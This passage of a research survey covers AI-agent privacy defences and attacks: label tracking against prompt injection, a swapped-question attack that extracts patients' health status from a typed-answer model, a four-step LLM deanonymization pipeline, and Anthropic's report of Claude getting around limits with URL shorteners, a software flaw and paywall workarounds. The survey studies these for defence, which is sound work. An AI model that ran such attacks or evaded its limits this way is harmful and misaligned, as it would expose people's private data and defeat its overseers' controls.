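CaMeL fixes more in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a separate interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. Each value is tagged with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags before allowing or denying each call. An attacker's text may corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program.

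CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in whether the plan can depend on what the tools return. Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL's plan cannot, while FIDES can open a hidden variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. Suppose a patient tells the clinic's assistant to do whatever the hospital letter asks. CaMeL cannot write a program for this, because it would need to read the letter first to know the steps. FIDES can read the letter, but its rules then block any consequential action unless a person approves it.

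*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than earlier defences, such as removing tools that a task doesn't need, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider CaMeL and FIDES comparable in scope and guarantees, but their experiments include only FIDES.

### Fewer approvals, and the tasks that still need them

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the AgentDojo table are unfair to label tracking, because in practice developers make an unprotected agent ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent can finish without asking anyone. On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%.

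Prudentia's planner receives the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them. It has to justify opening a hidden variable, and it can ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time but concentrates the risk in one decision, since a user who endorses the email without noticing an eleventh job has authorised that job too.

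Two other projects from late 2026 apply labels to tools with less predictable effects. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and Trampert (2026) label the individual elements of a web page and check the labels before a browser agent types, clicks or opens a link. No attacks succeeded on the 28 linked websites they built, but every element on those sites came with a correct label, which someone would have to supply on the open web.

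Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, add label tracking to the shell, the command line through which many agents run programs. Because a command's text is a poor guide to its effects, FLOWSH records what the command does. It runs the command in an isolated environment, notes every file it opens and every server it contacts, and joins their labels:

label of the command = conversation ⊔ arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ servers contacted

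FLOWSH keeps file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them, so it can discard them if they break a rule. It cannot take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the page's address can contain a secret.

Kim and colleagues ran 17 office and research tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They assumed that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. When FLOWSH blocked unsafe actions outright, none of the 40 attacks that reached the agent succeeded, but the agent completed 58.8% of the ordinary runs, compared with 94.1% without protection. When an ideal approver could authorise blocked actions, the agent completed 88.2% and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. An agent without label tracking needed 6.7 approvals for the same guarantee.

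The results depended heavily on the data involved:

| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with an ideal approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Some untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted and some confidential | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

Nearly all the burden falls on tasks that combine untrusted text with confidential data. A clinic has many such tasks, since answering a patient's email usually means consulting the patient's record. Human approvers are also imperfect. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

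The perfect score for trusted, confidential data offers limited reassurance, because FLOWSH's policy in these tests let an agent send confidential data anywhere as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the command. The policy would therefore allow an agent to overshare on its own, as when a model added a cardiology appointment to a weather request. Kim and colleagues note that removing this exception would catch such leaks, but would probably require more approvals and leave more tasks unfinished.

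### Keeping commands out and secrets in

Field types are much better at blocking an attacker's commands than at protecting private data. A 64-bit integer can hold only eight characters of plain text, too few for most commands, but it has almost twice the 33 bits needed to single out one person. If the clinic's schema stores appointment length as a 64-bit integer, an assistant can put a ten-digit patient number there and the validator will accept it. Allowing only 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes reduces the field's capacity to two bits.

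A single bit can reveal too much, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Treating every boolean as harmless makes sense for commands but not for diagnoses. Someone who can ask repeatedly can also combine small answers to learn more.

Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent shows how the two goals differ. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's emails contained a marker word from the private event descriptions, and no attack succeeded. But the protected agent still had to offer times when the user was free, so a recipient who kept rejecting them could gradually learn the user's schedule for the week. Types cannot prevent this, because the agent's job requires sharing some free times.

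The clearest evidence that typed answers leak comes from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of a commercial model that returns typed answers instead of text. An application gives Jev some information, a question and the allowed answers. Jev picks one of up to 255 options, gives the probability of "yes", or rates something on a scale. Developers use it for decisions such as which team should handle a customer's message.

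In the test, Jev received a customer's message together with a private record, and chose between billing, technical support and delivery. The attacker could write the message but not read the record. One message asked Jev to choose billing if the user had heart disease and technical support otherwise, and a second message reversed the two teams. The attacker then compared the answers:

| First answer | Answer after the reversal | Conclusion |
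|---|---|---|
| billing | technical support | heart disease |
| technical support | billing | no heart disease |
| any other pair | | no conclusion |

Wang and colleagues tried this on gender, age group, heart disease and ethnicity, with 200 records for each. They recovered the right value from Jev every time using only its choice of team, so hiding the probabilities would not have prevented this. The choices made by NanoJev, a small open model used for comparison, revealed nothing. Guesses based on its probabilities were right 73.0% of the time for gender but only 51.0% for heart disease, which is about chance.

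Each attribute was already written in the record that Jev read, so the results show that a typed answer can leak a stored fact. They do not show that Jev can deduce an undisclosed fact from other data, although the study calls this attribute inference. Excluding a field would prevent this leak, since Jev cannot reveal a heart condition it never receives, and Wang and colleagues recommend giving it as few sensitive fields as possible. The attack matters only where someone can send a message that the application combines with another person's record, for example by requesting a booking in another patient's name. The study does not measure how common such applications are.

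### Wrong labels, false values and unfinished schemas

A label check can fail when the labels are wrong or too broad. FIDES's tests used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. FLOWSH gives one label to everything from the same server, so a company's own code on GitHub and a stranger's comment there count as equally trustworthy. An administrator who trusts the server exposes the agent to attacks in such comments, while one who doesn't trust it prevents the agent from using the company's code freely. FLOWSH also combines the labels of everything a command reads, so it may treat a harmless file as confidential because the same command later opened a private one.

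Correct labels and types also don't guarantee that a value is true. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies false information that the agent acts on, rather than orders. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation instructions, and the agent finds a fake page that installs malicious software.

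A schema doesn't check whether the values it accepts are true. In the shopping test, a quarantined model working correctly would give a support score of 10 to a dishonest review full of praise. Using the median limits the effect of one such review, but not the effect of a seller who writes most of the reviews. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

Wang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could steer typed decisions. They gave Jev three tasks: choosing a support team, deciding whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, and rating the severity of a fault. Jev answered every question correctly until they added misleading text to the input. Two attacks designed for Jev then produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time on every task. One used a false account that was presented as replacing out-of-date information,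 and the other used a fixed passage optimised to push Jev towards the chosen answer. Older attacks were less consistent. Pretending to have special authority worked in 93.5% of the support cases but never in the cancellation cases. Every wrong answer was valid, so a validator would have accepted it. Wang and colleagues recommend checking such decisions against trusted data and requiring separate authorisation before a sensitive action.

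Someone also has to write a schema for every task. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bug reports for developing their agent, and needed considerable testing to find a handoff that worked. They suggest automating this work in future. A clinic's booking form would have the same problem, since its list of permitted needs might include interpreters and step-free access but omit guide dogs. Adding an "other" option with a box to explain would cover such cases, but it would also bring back a free-text field.

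## Forbidden inferences and what models deduce

A model can deduce a diagnosis from the service, time slot and age band on a booking form, even if the form has no "other" box. The clinic's rule against inferring health conditions can be read as four different bans, and an auditor could check only some of them.

### Four bans in one sentence

| What the rule bans | How the assistant would break it | Trace left behind |
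|---|---|---|
| Being able to infer | It could work out who has diabetes if someone asked | None in ordinary use; only a test reveals it |
| Inferring | While choosing a slot, it concludes that a patient has diabetes | Often none; sometimes a line of written reasoning or a search query |
| Recording the result | It writes "probably diabetic" in a note or in its memory | A stored entry or a sent message |
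| Acting on the result | It offers the patient an early slot because of the conclusion | A decision whose reason shows only in comparison with other decisions |

Banning the ability to make an inference is the strictest prohibition, and it works poorly for a clinic. Any model that can explain what metformin is for can also infer diabetes from a prescription for it. A test can show that a model has the ability, but if the model doesn't make the inference, the test shows only that one way of asking didn't work. Developers can try to erase the concept of diabetes from a model, but an assistant needs that concept to book a diabetic eye check.

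A model can break the ban on inferring a patient's condition without writing anything down. A ban on recording the inference is easier to police, although a monitor has to recognise paraphrases such as "keep an eye on her sugar". Acting on the inference leaves plenty of evidence, but an auditor has to compare how the model treats patients who differ only in their health to interpret it, as in a test for noninterference.

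Clinics that want a rule they can audit should therefore explicitly ban the assistant from both recording an inferred diagnosis and acting on it. If the rule bans only recording, the assistant may still give diabetic patients worse appointment slots. A rule that bans only acting on a diagnosis may leave it stored where an employer could find it.

### Why removing a field does not remove the fact

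A *proxy* is a piece of data that can stand in for another because the two tend to occur together, as postcode can for nationality. Bayes' rule gives the strength of a proxy. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after seeing a signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common the signal is among people with the condition as among people without it. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 99, and a certain pattern of bookings is 30 times as common among them as among other patients. For a patient with that pattern, the odds become 30 to 99, a probability of 30/129, or about 23%.

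Now add two more signals, such as always asking for the first slot of the day and asking whether to skip breakfast, each five times likelier with the condition. The odds rise to 750 to 99, or 88%. The same calculation in numbers of patients, with rates chosen to fit those ratios, looks like this:

| Patients | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
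| Show the booking pattern (60% and 2%) | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Also ask for the first slot (50% and 10%) | 30 | about 20 | 60% |
| Also ask about breakfast (50% and 10%) | 15 | about 2 | 88% |

No row uses a diagnosis field, so deleting that field changes nothing. Deleting the booking pattern, the strongest signal, helps only partly, because the other two signals together still raise the probability to 20%.

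The calculation assumes that the signals are independent both among patients with the condition and among those without it. If people ask about breakfast only because they have booked the first slot, the third signal adds little information and 88% is too high. A model that treats related signals as independent will be overconfident.

The example also shows that "must not infer" needs a threshold. Almost any booking slightly changes the probability of some condition, and the clinic's rule doesn't specify whether raising it from 1% to 23% counts as an inference. At 23%, more than three-quarters of the patients who fit the pattern don't have the condition, so a clinic that acted on the pattern would mostly be treating people as if they had an illness they don't have.

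### Dalenius's goal and why useful data cannot meet it

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict goal for statistical databases, which answer questions about groups of people. Nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from the database that they could not have learned without it. A rule that data must never support a conclusion about someone's health sets the same kind of goal.

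Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, presented a proof that no database can meet a formal version of this goal in general. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, state that the goal fails if the database is useful, which is the condition that matters in practice. The obstacle is *side information*, meaning whatever an observer already has from elsewhere.

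In the usual illustration, the radio presenter Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An observer has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but together with the published average it gives her exact height, even if the database contains no record of her.

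The general argument turns any useful answer into a key:

1. A useful database tells the observer something they could not have predicted. Call it *w*.
2. Let *s* be a secret about one person. Lock it with *w*, for example by flipping each bit of *s* where *w* has a 1, and call the result *z*.
3. Someone who holds only *z* learns nothing about *s*. Someone who holds *z* and gets *w* from the database can undo the flips and read *s*.

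Nobody carries around secrets locked as in step 2, but ordinary side information can work much like the remark about height, and an agent with web search can collect a lot of it. For example, a published study might find that most people with a certain booking pattern have diabetes. An employer who notices that pattern in an employee's calendar can then infer the diagnosis, even though the study included no data about the employee.

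### What differential privacy promises instead

Since no useful database can rule out every new inference, Dwork proposed measuring something narrower: how much a person's risk increases because their own record is in the data. Let *M* be a procedure that answers questions with some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. *M* satisfies *differential privacy* with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers:

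Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Differential privacy allows a record to have a small influence on the answer and limits its size, whereas noninterference would forbid any influence. With ε = 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any answer by at most about 1.105.

A common way to do this is to add random noise. If the clinics publish how many patients have diabetes, one patient can change the count by at most 1. Noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, is enough to hide that change. With ε = 0.1, the published figure is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 3,000 but makes a count of 4 useless. The blog post *still a brilliant idea* (2015) lists two papers from 2003 among the precursors to the idea of perturbing answers.

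In Bayesian terms, the limit caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε. If an observer already has every record except one patient's, an answer with ε = 0.1 can raise the probability that this patient has diabetes from 1% to at most 1.1%. With ε = 3.4, the likelihood ratio can reach 30, as strong as the booking pattern in the example. The values of ε add up over repeated questions, so a clinic has to limit how many it answers.

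In practice, people often accept larger values of ε. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) created artificial records from Malaysian population data using ε = 5, which permits a factor of 148 in the worst case.

However, differential privacy doesn't implement the clinic's rule. It preserves general patterns, including the link between certain bookings and diabetes, because learning such patterns is the purpose of collecting statistics. It also suits questions about many people, whereas a booking assistant must use one patient's details for each appointment.

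### Guessing attributes from ordinary text

The Bayes example assumed that someone had worked out the likelihood ratios. Language models learn many such patterns from their training text and can apply them to writing that looks harmless. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

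Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The labels were the researchers' judgements, so the figures measure agreement with careful human readers rather than with what the users would have said about themselves.

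Those results describe models from 2023. Their lasting importance is that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did. Profiling thousands of people used to take thousands of hours, which gave a ban on profiling some practical support.

### Putting a name to the person

Enough inferred attributes can identify someone. Older research had already identified people from structured data. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a purpose-built algorithm to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles.

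Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. They gave each agent 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings by one of those users, with the stars and dates slightly altered. The agent received plain instructions and could write its own code. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the purpose-built method, depending on its settings, and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method exceeded 97%. The agents' main advantage was therefore that they didn't need anyone to design an algorithm.

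In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people from free text instead of ratings. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so the correct identities were known, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the guesses it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

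To test larger numbers, they replaced the agent with a fixed procedure for finding a known person's pseudonymous account:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises each account's posts as a short biography.
2. **Search.** The program converts every biography into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to the target's LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** One model picks the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checks the choice.
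4. **Calibrate.** The program makes a guess only if the model's stated confidence is high enough.

The procedure was run on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. *Precision* is the share of its guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of people it correctly finds.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
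| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Signals also accumulated, as in the Bayes example. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Base rates matter here too. In the main tests every person had an account to find, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. If π is the share of people who have a matching account, then:

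precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is the recall, FMR is the rate of wrong guesses about people who have a match, and FPIR is the rate of guesses about people who have none. Suppose these are 50%, 2% and 1%. Precision is 96% if everyone has a match, but below 5% if only one person in 1,000 does. An attacker can raise precision by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate, using a separate set of Reddit accounts, that a version of their method would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one in 10,000 had a match.

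The recall figures probably overstate the danger to careful users, because people who link their LinkedIn profile have little reason to hide other details. Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent identified nine of the scientists, as far as the researchers could verify by hand, and apparently got two wrong.

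In *AGENTDOXX* (October 2026), Wen and Li addressed the problem of verifying such matches. For 822 people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit, they collected facts from web pages those people had linked. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an invented interview for each person about using AI at work, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then had fifteen combinations of model and settings try to name the speakers, most with up to ten web searches and the original Reddit forum blocked.

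The five best setups named 47.0–48.3% of the speakers. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also named 15–28% without search, from what they had learned in training. Cutting off an agent's web access therefore doesn't make "cannot identify" true. For six of the setups with search, keeping only the guesses the models themselves rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

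These speakers had all publicised themselves, so the rates don't apply to the general population. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, though they had no known identities to check them against. Mistakes can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

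### Linking people when nobody asked

In those experiments the model was told to identify a person, but Ko and colleagues also tested whether models do so during ordinary work. They built pairs of ten-record datasets, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person appearing in both. They kept the data the same and varied the request, asking for a routine analysis (such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more), a search for anyone who appears in both datasets, or a search for a named customer. The table shows how often each model identified the shared person, averaged over 60 pairs.

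| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

The top row shows that a ban on *asking* for identities would miss many cases. But Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, which partly explains the result. It is hard to relate customers' reviews to their spending without matching customers, so a ban on linking may forbid part of the task.

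A privacy instruction reduced Claude 4.5's rate in the routine analyses from 77% to 7%, while task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. When the request named a customer, the same instruction reduced task completion from 99% to 45%.

Wen and Li found that such an instruction can stop a model from naming a person without stopping it from finding the name. They told twelve setups not to identify anyone and tested them on 143 of the interviews. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But according to the search logs, the model had already retrieved the name in 37% of the runs where it withheld it. In 58% of those runs, it still described the person, for example by job, employer and research area, in enough detail to help someone else find them.

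Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview nor GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting ever gave a correct name, but Gemini retrieved pages containing the person's name in 62% of interviews and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 18%. Retrieving such a page doesn't prove that a model identified the person, since search results contain many names, but some logs leave little doubt. In one run, the model put the person's real name in two of its eight queries, received eight pages that named them, and returned an empty answer. This complies with a ban on recording the name but violates a ban on inferring it. The model also sent the name to the search provider.

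### Rewriting text to prevent inference

If users or organisations can't rely on a model to refrain from forbidden inferences, they can change the text before the model reads it. The simplest method is to mask names, places and dates. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial Microsoft Azure tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Masking worked best where users had stated a fact outright. On the labels that human readers found hardest, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, because the clues lay in ordinary phrases.

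Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured what such tools leave behind. They drew 100 profiles from US population data and had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts around them. After each tool had cleaned the texts, another GPT-4.1 prompt tried to recover the personal details. They counted a person as re-identified in either of two cases:

- the attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number;
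- the attacker recovered a combination of details that fewer than five people in the United States would be expected to share.

This is more informative than counting masked words, because missing a date of birth does far more damage than missing someone's sex.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method that rewrites text to defend against a simulated attacker. One model infers the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used, a second model rewrites those clues, and the process repeats. The method needs a list of attributes to protect.

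| Protection | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio, a masking tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Simulated attacker, exact list of 15 attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Simulated attacker, 5 of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Simulated attacker, Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

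The simulated attacker beat everything else when it had the right list of what to protect, but did no better than much cheaper tools when the list was partial or general. Like a deny-list, the method protects only what someone thought to name. The best result also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because GPT-4.1 served as both the simulated attacker and the real one. Azure's low rates came partly from deleting harmless text.

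A tool's performance also depends on where people use it. Chew and colleagues rebuilt the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers. In Malaysian English, OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 18% of people identifiable when the details were in standard form, but 59% when they were in unusual form. In Bahasa Malaysia, Presidio deleted so much that little of the text survived, yet 40% of people were still identifiable.

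Some attributes are harder to hide by rewriting than others. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several anonymization methods on Reddit-style text. Rewriting against a simulated attacker cut the accuracy of inferences about location from 59.3% to 16.3%, but about sex only from 89.0% to 74.8%. With only two options for sex, an attacker will often guess right by chance, and small clues are enough to improve the odds.

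The paper's own method, IntentAnony, first works out what a message is for and keeps the details that serve that purpose. On one dataset it leaked slightly less than the simulated-attacker method, with an average accuracy of 35.3% against 36.5%, and kept the text more usable. On another it leaked more, 41.0% against 33.4%. Accepting some leakage to keep the necessary details is reasonable for someone asking for advice about a divorce, who has to mention being married.

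*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a two-step defence that tries to make the attacker's model refuse. TRACE finds the words a model relies on most and rewrites them. RPS then adds a string of characters to the end of the text, chosen by trial and error so that a model asked about the writer begins its answer with a refusal.

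On open models, the combination reduced correct guesses from around 50% to below 5%. RPS needs to read the probabilities a model assigns to each next word. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't fully expose these, so Yan and colleagues could use only TRACE against their models. With the best versions of TRACE, GPT-4o still guessed correctly 26.7% of the time, down from 71.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.8%, down from 68.4%. An older method that simulates an attacker did slightly better against GPT-4o, reducing its accuracy to 25.7%.

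The success rate of below 5% rises to 13–16% if the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses. RPS also leaves every clue in place, so an attacker who deletes the odd-looking ending, or uses a model that ignores it, faces only TRACE's protection.

Rewriting text protects identities even less when attackers can search the web. Wen and Li masked names and places in their 143 interviews with Presidio, and at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the speakers. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. But several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details would also make the text useless for many purposes, such as medical records.

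### What people expect a model to deduce

Some designs let the user decide, as ArguShield does when it asks before sending a doubtful value. That works only if users can tell what a value reveals. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft et al., 2025) tested this ability in 240 people in the United States. Each person read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one of the eight could be inferred from each text.

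On average, participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did fairly well on location and relationship status, scoring over 60%, but recognised occupation only 21% of the time. For example, a model could infer that the writer of "folks respected me driving them around more" drove a taxi. Participants also often expected inferences that the text didn't support. They knew the study was about privacy, so people chatting with an assistant may notice even less.

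The participants then learned which attribute the text revealed and tried to rewrite it. Only 28% of their versions stopped the model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In the taxi driver's text, for example, one participant changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides", which kept the clue, while ChatGPT wrote "when interacting with them", which removed it.

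Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. In a sample the researchers balanced between successes and failures, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, replacing a specific detail with a general one worked 67% of the time, and making the statement vaguer worked 71% of the time.

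## Prohibitions built into the model by instruction or training

Developers can also try to make the model itself follow a prohibition, by writing the rule into its instructions or by training the model. A model that has only been instructed can still draw the forbidden conclusion, so the prohibition depends on the model following the instruction. Some kinds of training are meant to remove the ability to draw that conclusion.

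### Telling a model what not to do

A clinic could write "do not infer the patient's health conditions" in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. AI companies advise developers to use such prohibitions sparingly. *Constraint Framing*, a guide to a prompt-writing technique, quotes Anthropic's advice to "tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do" and OpenAI's advice to keep words like "never" for rules without exceptions. In one of Anthropic's examples, the developer replaces "never use ellipses" with the reason for the rule: a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and mispronounce any ellipses.

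The guide calls the evidence for positive wording unambiguous, but two of the main studies it cites tested how well models understand negation, not whether they obey negative instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) asked models whether sentences were true, and the models did much worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) inserted "not" into multiple-choice questions and found that the larger models of the time scored below chance. A model could wrongly reject "a whale is not a fish" and still obey an instruction not to mention whales.

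The privacy instructions tested by Fu and Fu and by Roh and colleagues are closer to the clinic's case, and they had opposite effects in the two studies. Neither study compared positive and negative wordings of the same rule, so the effect of the word "not" remains unclear.

The clinic's rule does have a positive version: "Choose a slot using only the clinic, the service, the age band and the times the patient asked for." This is an allow-list of reasons, and it tells the model what to do as well as what to avoid. *Constraint Framing* still recommends a prohibition when three conditions hold:

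- someone outside the development team has to check the rules one by one;
- no short positive version exists, as with "do not claim regulatory approval";
- a single violation would be very costly.

The guide suggests listing at most about seven prohibitions and giving an alternative for each where possible. A clinic might write, "Do not guess at a diagnosis. If a patient describes symptoms, offer a call with a nurse." The guide warns that a determined user can get a model to break such a rule, and it recommends a separate software check wherever a developer needs a guarantee.

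### Whether a developer's rule outranks the user's

A patient might ask the assistant to do what the clinic has forbidden. OpenAI deals with such conflicts in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

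*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect such a ranking. It combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with pairs of constraints that no answer could satisfy together. For example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The tests covered six kinds of conflict, and each constraint in a pair took a turn in the system prompt, which gave 1,200 test prompts. A program scored every answer.

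The table shows how often each model satisfied a constraint given alone, and how often it satisfied only the system prompt's constraint when the user gave a contradictory one. In the "emphasised" version, the system prompt also included an instruction to always follow the constraint. The last column averages all the conflict tests, including some with longer prompts.

| Model | One constraint alone | Conflict | Conflict, emphasised | Average of all conflict tests |
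|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The models could follow each constraint, but when the two conflicted they mostly didn't prioritize the one in the system prompt. Some of these failures were answers that satisfied neither constraint, such as text that mixed capitals and lower case. The models rarely mentioned the conflict. GPT-4o pointed it out in 12% of its answers, and in those it almost never followed the user's constraint alone.

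The models also had biases unrelated to rank. In one kind of conflict, one instruction was to include the words "awesome" and "need", and the other was to leave them out. When both came in the same message with no ranking, all six models tended to leave the words out. This is weak evidence against the view that models handle prohibitions badly. But a model can leave out a word like "awesome" by accident, whereas it can hardly avoid recognising what a prescription for metformin is for.

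Geng and colleagues found that labelling the constraints in the prompt and stating which took priority helped every model, though models often still fell back on their preferences. When they further trained the smallest Llama model on some kinds of conflict, its results on the other kinds were uneven.

These results come from single exchanges with 2024 models, and the conflicts were about format. Companies train models much harder on safety rules than on sentence counts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would break a rule on health. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better with the Model Spec than its older ones did, and attributes a small part of the difference to judging old models by recent rules. It says its models still fall short because training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and cannot cover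 every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in an unfamiliar case.

### Claude's ways around restrictions

More recent evidence comes from a company's account of its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, sorts the incidents into four categories:

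- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the behaviour as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

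The URL shorteners show how an agent can follow the wording of a limit and still get around it. A shortener creates a new address that forwards to the original, so a check of only the requested address misses the real destination. A clinic that blocked its assistant from opening one patient database could have the same problem if another tool returned the same records.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the incidents by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Claude therefore can't act on real websites during those tests, whatever it has learned about respecting limits. The incidents don't show how often Claude disobeys a written prohibition, because Anthropic's incident categories include no rate and at least some of the limits were built into websites and tools, so Claude may not have been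 instructed to respect them.

### Training a model to refuse

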